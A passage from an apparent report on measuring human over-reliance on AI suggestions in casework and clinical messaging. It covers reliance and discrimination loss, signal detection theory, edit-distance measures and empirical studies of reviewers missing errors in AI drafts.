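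Later events can settle some cases without relying on anyone's opinion. Taib and colleagues used tissue tests or three years of follow-up to establish who had cancer. Benefits offices have appeals, but people who wrongly receive money rarely appeal, and many who wrongly lose it don't either. Reference answers taken from appeals would therefore miss many wrong refusals and almost all wrong grants.

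Rule checks are quicker. Under California's food stamp rules, for example, an older client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability cannot. A program could check every file for wrongly allowed deductions, provided the file records the client's age and disability status correctly. It would find only the kinds of error that someone had written a rule for, and if it used the same faulty data as the suggestion, it would repeat the mistake.

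Researchers who plant an error know what they changed, but the changed suggestion isn't always clearly wrong. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores and discarded eight, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge that the video didn't supply. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Gosciak and colleagues chose the most plausible wrong answer available for each question, which probably made their chatbot more misleading than one that makes ordinary mistakes.

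### When several answers are defensible

Much casework has no single right answer. Two competent caseworkers could disagree about whether a family's circumstances justify a hardship payment, or whether someone had a good reason for missing an appointment. If a panel would refuse the payment and the system suggests granting it, a reviewer who accepts may be using the discretion that the law gives her rather than making a mistake. On this view, the wrong acceptance rate partly measures disagreement with whoever set the reference answers.

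The objection partly holds even for expert work with a detailed scoring guide. When the 12 teaching experts scored the videos alone, their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

An agency can avoid much of the problem by counting only clear legal or factual errors, such as using a repealed rule, attributing one person's income to another or ignoring a medical report in the file. Reviewers should catch these whatever they think about the merits of the case. When the suggestion is an amount, the agency could ask several experienced caseworkers to assess the file separately. If they award between 18 and 26 care hours, a suggestion of 24 is not an error, but one of 40 probably is.

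This narrower rate is fairer to reviewers, but it leaves out poor judgment that breaks no rule. Clear errors are presumably easier to catch than doubtful ones, so the rate may overstate how careful reviewers are with the rest of the file. The rate also can't detect a system whose suggestions are all defensible but biased in one direction. If the system always suggested 18 hours where caseworkers would have awarded anything from 18 to 26, reviewers could accept every suggestion without making an error that the rate counts, and clients would receive less care than before.

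## Can following too often be separated from following in the wrong cases?

A reviewer may accept wrong suggestions because she follows the system too often, or because she picks the wrong suggestions to follow. An agency needs to know which problem it has, because warning her that the system makes mistakes would probably make her follow it less but would not help her find the mistakes.

The wrong acceptance rate can't separate following too often from following in the wrong cases, and it sometimes suggests too much reliance when there is too little. Caseworker C's rate of 96% looks like overreliance, yet she would have made more correct decisions by accepting every suggestion. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published studies. When people who see an AI's suggestions do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But studies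 that classify each case afterwards attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong suggestions, which they call overreliance.

### Comparing a reviewer with an ideal one

Guo and colleagues compare the real reviewer with an ideal one who makes the best use of the same information. In each case, the ideal reviewer must choose between the real reviewer's initial judgment and the suggestion. She knows how often each is right in cases of this kind, but not which is right this time.

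Consider again the caseworker who disagreed with 40 suggestions, 25 of which were right. Suppose 20 of these cases were simple files, where the suggestion was right 18 times, and 20 were disputed files with conflicting evidence, where it was right only 7 times. Counting each right decision as one point, the framework gives these values:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* | Reliance level | Probability of choosing the suggestion when it differs from the initial judgment | 29 / 40 = 72.5% |
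| *R*∅ | Rational baseline | Score from always following or never following, whichever is better | 25 |
| *R* | Rational benchmark | Score of the ideal reviewer | 31 |
| *Δ* | Value of rational complementation | Possible gain, *R* − *R*∅ | 6 |
| *R*ᵐ | Mis-reliant rational benchmark | Best score for someone who follows as often as the real reviewer | 28.3 |
| *B* | Behavioural performance | Score of the real reviewer | 26 |

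The reliance level is the same as the switch rate. The ideal reviewer follows the suggestion in every simple file and keeps the initial judgment in every disputed one, which gives 18 + 13 = 31 right decisions. The ideal reviewer's reliance level is 50% and the caseworker's is 72.5%, so by this definition the caseworker over-relies.

To find *R*ᵐ, suppose the ideal reviewer had to follow 29 suggestions. She would follow all 20 in the simple files and nine in the disputed ones. Since she can't tell the disputed files apart, she would get 18 + 9 × 0.35 + 11 × 0.65 = 28.3 right on average. Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two parts:

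- reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / *Δ* = (31 − 28.3) / 6 = 45%
- discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / *Δ* = (28.3 − 26) / 6 = 38%

The caseworker therefore lost 45% of the possible gain by following too often and 38% by following in the wrong files. She achieved the remaining 17% by getting one more decision right than she would have if she had accepted every suggestion.

If she had followed 18 suggestions in simple files and 11 in disputed ones, her expected score would be about 26. Compared with the best way to follow 29 suggestions, she would have rejected two that were probably right and accepted two that were probably wrong. Each swap of a probably right suggestion for a probably wrong one reduces the number of right decisions by 1.1 on average.

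The framework measures reliance loss by its effect on results, so following too often adds little to the loss when the two answers are about equally likely to be right. Following a suggestion in a disputed file reduces the number of right decisions by 0.3 on average. If the suggestion had been right in nine of those 20 files instead of seven, the reduction would have been only 0.1.

### What the reviewer could have known

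The ideal reviewer still makes nine mistakes, accepting two wrong suggestions in the simple files and rejecting seven correct ones in the disputed files. These mistakes count as over-reliance and under-reliance under the traditional definition that Raees and Papangelis describe, but not under Guo and colleagues' definition, because nobody with the same information could do better on average. An accepted error in a simple file is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer relies too much.

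This gives a precise form to Fok and Weld's proposal to judge the choice instead of the outcome. It also makes the verdict depend on what the reviewer knew. The ideal reviewer knows that the system is right in only 35% of disputed files. A caseworker who never hears how appeals turn out may have no way to learn this. If all she knew was that the system is right in 25 of every 40 disagreements, her best policy would be to accept every suggestion, and she did slightly better than that.

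Some of the reviewer's loss may therefore be the agency's responsibility. Guo and colleagues distinguish reviewers who are wrong about how often the system is right from those who know this but fail to apply it to the case in front of them. Telling staff the system's tested accuracy might help the first group. The second may need better incentives, a clearer display or a procedure that makes them think before they accept a suggestion.

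### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was 87% accurate and unaided people 51%, according to *Beyond AI advice*, which uses the same data. Accepting every suggestion would have beaten the participants in all five conditions that showed the AI's answer. It would also have beaten an ideal reviewer who followed the AI as rarely as the participants did, so the reliance loss alone was larger than the whole possible gain.

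That possible gain was small because people who do little better than chance can add little to an accurate system. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. But they found that participants who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, with about the same reliance loss.

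The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the US law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants with the AI did better than the participants or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Explanations did not help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirms that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal reviewer would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making them more sceptical in general would probably not have helped much.

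In a 2021 experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton compared people who predicted whether defendants would be rearrested before seeing a suggestion with people who saw the suggestion first. They found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the group that judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Deciding first may therefore bring people closer to the right rate of following without helping them choose which suggestions to follow. The results of the experiment with veterinary radiologists were consistent with this.

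### How the sorting of cases changes the split

The 45% and 38% figures depend on sorting the files into simple and disputed ones. If the agency cannot sort them at all, the best policy is to accept every suggestion, and there is no possible gain to divide. If it treats every file as unique, the ideal reviewer effectively knows the answer and gets all 40 right.

| How the agency sorts the files | *R* | *R*ᵐ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Gain achieved |
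|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25 | 22.3 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Simple and disputed | 31 | 28.3 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Every file separately | 40 | 36 | 27% | 67% | 7% |

Finer sorting makes the caseworker look worse at telling good suggestions from bad, even though her decisions are the same. Guo and colleagues' main results use the finest sorting, which they say gives an upper limit on what an ideal reviewer could achieve. They then grouped similar cases, checked on held-out data that the groups were not too fine, and reached the same conclusions. The finding that the main problem in the law-school experiment was telling good suggestions from bad is therefore fairly solid, but the exact size of each loss is much less certain.

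An agency would also need more than 40 disagreements. A suggestion that was right in 7 of 20 disputed files could plausibly be right in 18% to 57% of such files. If the true rate were at the top of that range, the ideal reviewer would follow the suggestion in those files too.

### What the reviewer can add to the system

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, extend the approach by asking how much useful information each set of decisions contains. They define the value of information as how much it improves an ideal decision-maker's expected payoff. This value can't be negative because she can ignore the information, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out. People who do worse with a system's suggestions than without them must therefore be misusing them.

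In data on detecting faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible value and people's unaided judgments about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, less than half the value in the predictions themselves. In a test with chest X-rays, radiologists' reports contained information that five AI models lacked, and vice versa. An agency could use the same comparison to check whether its reviewers know anything useful that the system does not, because if they don't, even perfect discrimination would gain nothing.

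The 2025 paper also tests an explanation designed to improve discrimination. 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. The explanation highlighted the features that gave the AI information people's own estimates usually missed. Average error fell by 6.9 percentage points with this explanation, 5.9 with an ordinary one and 6.0 with no explanation. This is a proof of concept, because the researchers had disguised two features so that the AI could use them but people could not interpret them. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses the same idea to train language models to point out useful details that a decision-maker has overlooked in a text.

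### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory makes a similar separation with simpler data. It describes how well someone distinguishes a signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who check AI outputs, with wrong outputs as the signal.

Suppose each suggestion makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and she overrides it if her suspicion passes a *threshold*. Wrong suggestions make her more suspicious on average than correct ones, but some correct suggestions make her more suspicious than some wrong ones. Her *sensitivity* is the difference between the two averages. If she lowers her threshold, she will catch more errors but also reject more correct suggestions. She can catch more errors without rejecting more correct suggestions only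 if her sensitivity increases.

If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong suggestions, two rates are enough to calculate both quantities: the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The catch rate is 100% minus the wrong acceptance rate, and the false-alarm rate is the same as the wrong override rate. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

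- sensitivity *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- threshold *c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

In her 40 disagreements, the caseworker rejected 6 of 15 wrong suggestions (40%) and 5 of 25 correct ones (20%). Her sensitivity is −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59, and her threshold is −½ × (−0.25 − 0.84) = 0.55. A sensitivity of 0 would mean she couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones. A positive threshold means she is reluctant to override suggestions.

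| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This caseworker, 40 disagreements | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| This caseworker, all 200 cases | 19% | 3% | 1.02 | 1.38 |
| Caseworker B | 80% | 1.1% | 3.15 | 0.73 |
| Caseworker C | 4% | 5.1% | −0.11 | 1.70 |

B and C override equally often, but B is highly sensitive and C has no useful sensitivity. The top two rows describe the same person. Her sensitivity is higher across all 200 cases because that figure also reflects her own ability to judge files, which makes her agree with correct suggestions more often than with wrong ones. An agency should not compare sensitivity measured on disagreements with sensitivity measured on all cases.

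Caseworker A, who accepts everything, has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, for which *z* is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to the number of rejections and one case to the total before calculating each rate. This gives A a sensitivity of 0.94, though she has shown no sign of telling wrong suggestions from correct ones. She gets this score only because she saw far fewer wrong suggestions than correct ones, so the added half case raises her catch rate more than her false-alarm rate. An agency looking for rubber-stamping should leave sensitivity blank for reviewers who accept everything.

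A change in the display can move the threshold while barely changing sensitivity. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI's help. More detailed displays raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the rate of overriding wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%. By the formulas above, sensitivity rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, while the threshold for overriding rose from 0.31 to 0.56. The main change was that people became more willing to accept the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

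*Beyond AI advice* found the opposite tendency across ten datasets with 1,229 decision-makers. When people disagreed with an AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These averages imply a low sensitivity of about 0.43 and a threshold of −0.63, so people tended to reject suggestions. They were right in about 52% of disagreements, whereas they would have been right in about 62% if they had always followed the AI. With the best threshold for their sensitivity, they would have reached only about 63%. The tasks ranged from skin cancer to beer reviews, so these averages are rough.

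The paper also tests a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides the case if they disagree. Nobody has to evaluate the AI's advice. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The tie-breakers' sensitivity was only slightly higher, at about 0.48, so most of the improvement came from siding with the AI more often. An agency would have to pay for a second review in the 20% to 49% of cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

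### Following less often can make things worse

For the caseworker with 40 disagreements, the two methods seem to give opposite advice. Guo and colleagues' ideal reviewer follows 50% of the suggestions, so the caseworker's 72.5% is too high. In signal detection theory, the threshold that gives the most right decisions is:

- best *c* = ln(correct suggestions / wrong suggestions) / *d′* = ln(25 / 15) / 0.59 = 0.87

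Her actual threshold is 0.55, so she overrides slightly too often. With the best threshold she would follow about 33 of the 40 suggestions and get 26.2 decisions right on average, hardly more than the 26 she already gets.

The methods give different results because they compare the caseworker with different reviewers. The ideal reviewer can tell simple files from disputed ones and knows how reliable the system is on each. Signal detection theory instead uses a reviewer with the caseworker's own sensitivity. If she copied the ideal reviewer by following only 20 suggestions, without getting better at choosing them, she would get about 24.3 files right, fewer than if she accepted every suggestion.

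She therefore cannot recover her reliance loss just by being more cautious. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other. The agency would do better to mark the disputed files and tell her how often the system is wrong in them. If she used that information well, she would follow the system less often.

### When one mistake is worse than another

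So far every mistake has counted equally, but a wrongful refusal may do far more harm than an overpayment. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the standard result that the best threshold depends on how much good or harm each outcome does and on how common the signal is. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) accordingly describe over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes.

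Suppose a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as an overpayment. A reviewer risks a wrongful refusal by following a suggestion to refuse and an overpayment by overriding it, so she should follow it only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The risks are reversed for a suggestion to grant, so she should follow it if it is more than 25% likely to be right.

Suppose also that half the suggestions in each group of 20 files were to refuse and half were to grant, and that both kinds were equally accurate. The ideal reviewer would still follow every suggestion in the simple files, where suggestions are 90% likely to be right. In the disputed files, where they are 35% likely to be right, she would now follow the ten suggestions to grant and reject the ten suggestions to refuse. Her reliance level would rise from 50% to 75%, and the caseworker's 72.5% would count as slightly too low.

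The ideal reviewer would make 28 right decisions instead of 31. But if an overpayment counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as three, total harm would fall from 18 units to 14.

If a wrongful refusal were ten times as bad, she would follow every suggestion to grant and none to refuse, even in the simple files. Her reliance level would return to 50%, as when both errors were equally bad, but she would be following different suggestions. A single reliance level can therefore hide the most important choice, which is which suggestions to follow. This is another reason to report suggestions to grant and to refuse separately. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) similarly shows that the best use of a decision aid requires a different threshold for each of the system's two possible suggestions.

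Reasonable people may disagree about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so an agency could repeat the calculation with several ratios and see whether its conclusions change. Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper offers a more general check, which tests whether one system is more informative than another across a whole family of scoring rules.

### When there is no independent judgment

The framework also requires an estimate of what people would have decided alone. Guo and colleagues assume that the reviewer forms her own view and also considers the suggestion. If nobody recorded an initial judgment, an agency can estimate the reliance level by comparing two groups, as *Beyond AI advice* does for some of its datasets. Suppose the system suggests refusing a claim. If 50% of caseworkers would grant it without seeing the suggestion and 30% grant it after seeing one, then 20 of every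 50 caseworkers who would have disagreed, or 40%, seem to have followed the system. With only a few caseworkers per file, chance differences between the groups could easily be larger than the effect of the suggestion. The estimate also applies only to the group, so it cannot be used to identify which caseworkers followed the system.

The framework covers only a choice between the two answers, not a compromise between two amounts. Like the switch-based rates, it also leaves out the 16 mistakes that the caseworker and the system shared from the start.

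The assumption that reviewers form their own view is least likely to hold where an agency suspects rubber-stamping. A reviewer who accepted all 40 suggestions would have a reliance loss of 100% and a discrimination loss of zero, whether or not she had read the files. The discrimination loss would be zero because someone who follows every suggestion can't follow the wrong ones in place of the right ones.

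## What do edits to a draft reveal?

When a system drafts a whole decision letter, the reviewer can keep or change the outcome, facts, reasons and wording separately. Ibrahim and colleagues think agreement and switch rates work badly for generated text because these measures require a single answer that is right or wrong. They ask, for example, whether someone who accepts a language model's argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on it. One of their proposals is to measure how much the final text differs from the draft. Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients commonly do this already, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

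### Counting the edits

The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. Machine translation researchers later adapted it to measure how much a person had to correct a machine's translation. It can count characters or words, and the examples here count words.

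Suppose a system drafts this letter:

> You are eligible for the allowance. We counted your income as £310 a week. You can appeal within one month.

The file shows that the household's income is really £410 a week, which is over the limit, so the letter should refuse the allowance. The caseworker inserts "not" before "eligible". To find the distance, a program fills in a table with the draft's words down the side and the final text's words along the top. Each cell holds the distance between the draft up to that row and the final text up to that column. For the first few words, the table looks like this:

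| | (start) | you | are | not | eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| you | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| are | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| eligible | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program fills each cell with the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus 1, for deleting a word of the draft
- the cell to the left plus 1, for inserting a word
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the two words differ (a substitution) and plus 0 if they match

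The bottom right-hand cell gives the distance, which is 1. The rest of the letter is unchanged, so the distance for the whole letter is also 1.

One edit is a bigger change to a short letter than to a long one, so researchers usually divide by the length of the text. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, turn the result into a reliance score:

- reliance = 1 − edit distance / number of words in the longer text

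The draft has 20 words and the final letter has 21, so the caseworker's score is 1 − 1/21, or 0.95. A score of 1 would mean she changed nothing.

Because the score is divided by the length of the longer text, additions lower it. If a caseworker kept all 20 words of a draft and added 20 more about where to get advice, her score would be 0.5, although she had accepted everything the system wrote. Moving text also lowers the score. A caseworker who moves the sentence about appeals to the top seems to have deleted it and written a new one. The translation edit rate, a measure from machine translation, avoids this by counting a moved phrase as a single edit.

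### A small edit can matter more than a large one

Here are four things the caseworker might do with the draft. The last is to rewrite it as "You qualify for the allowance. Your weekly income is £310. If you disagree, please appeal within one month."

| Final letter | Edits | Reliance score | Right outcome | Right income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft unchanged | 0 | 1.00 | no | no |
| "Not" inserted | 1 | 0.95 | yes | no |
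| "Not" inserted, £310 changed to £410 | 2 | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Style polished | 10 | 0.50 | no | no |

The polished letter has by far the lowest reliance score, but it still grants an allowance to a household that doesn't qualify. The fully corrected letter differs from the draft by only two words. An agency that used edit distance to detect rubber-stamping would therefore be more suspicious of the caseworker who found both mistakes than of the one who polished the wording and missed them.

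Martin-Boyle and colleagues count all edits equally because they wanted to know whether people changed the text, not whether the changes improved it. However, they first reduce words to their dictionary forms and remove common ones such as "the" and "for", while keeping "no", "not" and "nor". If they removed those too, inserting "not" would leave the caseworker's score at 1, as though she had signed the draft unchanged.

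Their experiment shows that a reliance score can be a poor measure of checking. They asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two texts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. Participants saw ordinary source citations for one text and used an interface for the other that matched each of the model's claims to evidence in the papers and listed claims the model had left out. The interface lowered their average trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. Their average reliance score was 0.75 with the interface and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

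Over half the participants said they were short of time, which may explain why greater doubt did not lead to more edits. But edit distance cannot show whether someone checked a text and approved it or never checked it. One participant made no edits after asking the model questions to verify its answers, while another had not read any of the papers and figured that the AI was "close enough".

### Standard text makes every draft look accepted

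Official letters and forms contain a lot of standard text. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes a system that drafts bids for public contracts in Australia and New Zealand. In one bid that a person completed from the system's draft, 26% of the ten-word sequences also appeared in the blank form, because the bid still contained the buyer's questions and instructions. A simple comparison with the draft would count all of this as text the person had accepted from the system.

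After excluding the form's text, Yu and colleagues found that 20.5% of the person's answers came from the draft. The person kept only 7.9% of the system's answers, presumably because it had written much more than the person needed. For the median answer, the person kept 1.2% of the system's wording. The person discarded all its answers about pricing, where the system had left placeholders. These figures describe a single bid, but they show how different a document can look once the standard text is excluded.

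In a decision letter, the effect could be larger. If the 20-word draft came with 180 words of standard text about appeals and data protection, the caseworker's ten stylistic edits would give a distance of 5% instead of 50%. Her reliance score would rise from 0.50 to 0.95, even though she made the same edits.

An agency can avoid this by removing the template from both versions before comparing them. It should check the template separately, because an outdated appeal deadline there would appear in every letter unless someone corrected it, and the comparison would not show those corrections.

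### Physicians who edited the draft and left the error

In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors correct mistakes in drafted messages. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it.

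Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the diabetic ketoacidosis. Epocrates reports that, for each of the four errors, 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix the draft adequately. The wrong acceptance rate was therefore 65% to 75%. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

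Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft without editing it. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four, and possibly as many as eight, edited the draft and still sent the error. A hospital that looked only for untouched drafts would therefore have overlooked roughly a third to a half of the missed errors.

Edit size would not have identified the careful physicians either. Correcting the name of the medicine took one word, while a safe reply about the sick child needed a different message. Average edit distance would have given the second correction far more weight, and a physician who rewrote the stomach-bug advice in a warmer tone might have looked just as thorough.

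These rates are imprecise because there were only 20 physicians. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. The rates also don't show how many physicians would have overlooked the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. But most of the physicians sent messages that could have harmed a patient, and several did so after editing the draft.

### Counting changes to the decision

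The simplest improvement is to count changes to the outcome, the facts and the reasons separately from changes to the wording. Ibrahim and colleagues list this kind of "component-level acceptance" among their proposed measures. For the housing letter, the agency would record whether the caseworker changed the outcome, the income figure or the rule the letter applied. It would then count no changes to the decision in the polished letter and two in the fully corrected one.

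Edits that change a letter's substance are easiest to detect if the system stores the outcome, amounts and dates in separate fields and inserts them into the letter. A program can then compare the fields exactly, even if the caseworker rewrites the surrounding text. Changes to the reasons are harder to classify because a caseworker can explain the same rule in different words, or apply a different rule by changing one word. The agency could have a person classify these changes in a sample of letters.

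Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compare texts sentence by sentence instead. They split a clinician's reply into sentences, and a language model looks for the content of each one in the AI's draft. If the model finds it, the sentence is an expected match. If not, it is an expected addition, and whatever remains unmatched in the draft is an expected deletion. These counts give two rates:

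- precision = share of the draft that the clinician would not have to delete
- recall = share of the clinician's reply that she would not have to add

The overall score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the housing example, the polished letter should score 100% because all three sentences make the same points as before. Inserting "not" should leave two matches out of three, for a score of 67%. The polished letter then ranks higher, as it should, provided that the model detects that "not" reverses the first sentence.

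Seegmiller and colleagues also score whether the draft and the reply cover the same themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms or plans for treatment. They gave three small language models minimal instructions, tested them on 300 real patient messages, and compared the drafts with replies by paid clinicians. The average score was 0.10 for content and 0.58 for themes, which means the drafts often covered the same themes as the clinicians' replies but rarely the same specifics. The models had particular trouble asking patients for more information.

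The clinicians wrote their replies without editing the drafts, so the scores predict how much editing they would do to turn a draft into their own reply. A clinician who saw a different but equally good draft might send it unchanged. An agency could measure what reviewers actually changed by applying the same method to its drafts and final letters.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest scoring how similar in meaning the draft and the final text are, for both sentences and whole paragraphs. Such scores are less affected by polishing than a word count is, but they could well miss a reversal, since "you are eligible" and "you are not eligible" are about the same subject and share nearly all their words.

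Another approach is to weight edits by the mental effort they require. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give corrections of facts and meaning more weight than superficial changes. They tested their measure on records of people revising AI-written suggestions, using editing time as a sign of effort. The measure had a correlation of 0.686 with editing time, compared with 0.587 for ordinary edit distance, so it accounted for about 47% of the variation in editing time instead of 34%.

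The weights would help with the housing letter by making the changed income figure count for more than a changed adjective. But a measure that predicts editing time well could still miss most of a caseworker's work, because she might spend half an hour finding the right income and two seconds typing it.

### How much of the work the system did

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to measure the work instead of the text. They record a person's screen, keystrokes and mouse actions, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. Wherever the person used AI, another model estimates the steps that an average person would have taken without it. If *n* is the number of steps the person took and *m* the estimated number without AI, then:

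- offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Suppose a housing decision normally takes ten steps, five to check the evidence and five to write the letter. A caseworker who checks the evidence herself and uses the system's letter takes six steps, because using the letter counts as one. Her offloading score is (10 − 6) / 10, or 40%. A colleague who accepts the system's assessment of the evidence in one step and then writes the whole letter herself also scores 40%. Edit distance would make the colleague look more independent because she wrote the letter, even though she left the decision to the system.

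The score alone doesn't distinguish the two caseworkers either, but the list of steps does. Padmakumar and colleagues also classify what people ask the AI to do, such as help plan or carry out a task, and whether they reuse, adapt, question or reject what it produces. An agency looking for rubber-stamping would probably learn more from these categories than from the overall fraction.

To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues gave 40 freelance developers either one or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group.

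| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of AI-written code kept | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental workload | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Only the difference in offloading scores was statistically significant. But the share of AI-written code was almost three times as high in the one-hour group, and the *p*-value for that difference was not far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the offloading score detects reliance better than a measure of the text people kept.

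Padmakumar and colleagues paired the score with a test of how well the developers understood their own code, because a high score does not mean that someone relied on AI too much. The correlation was only −0.145. It became −0.44 after the researchers left out one group, about 30% of participants, who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. Some of them had used AI for features they did not know how to build. The researchers identified the excluded group from the same results, so the stronger correlation needs confirming with new participants.

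The score also counts every step as equal effort and depends on a model's prediction of what an average person would have done. When people checked those predictions, they rated more than 85% of the sampled steps as plausible. To compute the score, an agency would have to record its caseworkers' screens and keystrokes, including clients' private information, and it would still need other evidence to interpret the result.

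### Edits describe only the drafts that people used

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined records from 75 healthcare staff at a large New York health system. They used 19.4% of the AI-generated drafts. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff could start from the draft or from a blank reply, and they tended to choose drafts that were shorter, more readable and more informative.

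The drafts they used were therefore probably better than average and needed fewer edits. Suppose staff use 194 of 1,000 drafts and change an average of 15% of the text in those they use. If each ignored draft counts as completely rewritten, the average edit distance for all 1,000 is about 84%. Someone who saw only the 15% might conclude that staff accept nearly everything the system writes.

Selection can also make a trend misleading. In New York, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved its instructions to the AI. If staff in such a system start using drafts they would previously have ignored, and these need more editing than the ones they already used, the average edit distance will rise even though the drafts are better.

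People's choices about which drafts to use can also distort comparisons between them. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) found that primary care nurses used 11% of the drafts available to them, while clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44%. If the nurses made fewer edits, it might only be because they were choosier about which drafts to start from.

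*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. The overlap in the table is ROUGE-1, a standard word-matching score.

| How the clinician wrote the reply | Replies | Median overlap with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Started from the draft, match of at least 10% | 227 | 86% |
| Started from the draft, match below 10% | 302 | 58% |
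| Started from a blank page | 390 | 16% |

The 86% figure describes only a quarter of the replies, so it does not show that clinicians changed very little overall. Replies that clinicians wrote from a blank page still shared 16% of their words with the draft, so some overlap would occur even if nobody copied anything.

In the middle row, replies with a match below 10% had an overlap of 58%, which also looks contradictory. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues grouped the replies by a different score, BLEU-1, and the gap probably arises because the two scores don't handle differences in length the same way. An agency that switched formulas could therefore see a large change in apparent reliance even if its staff worked exactly as before.

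### What untouched drafts add

An average edit distance can hide the drafts that nobody changed. One caseworker might change 10% of every draft, while another leaves 80% of her drafts untouched and changes half the text in the rest. Both have an average distance of 10%. The agency should therefore report the overall average, the share of untouched drafts, and the average for edited drafts.

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a small group of this kind by comparing 71,173 sections of AI-drafted medical notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. Overall, clinicians cut the number of everyday health terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%. But four of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify showed no change in any section, which an average for the whole hospital system would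 have concealed.

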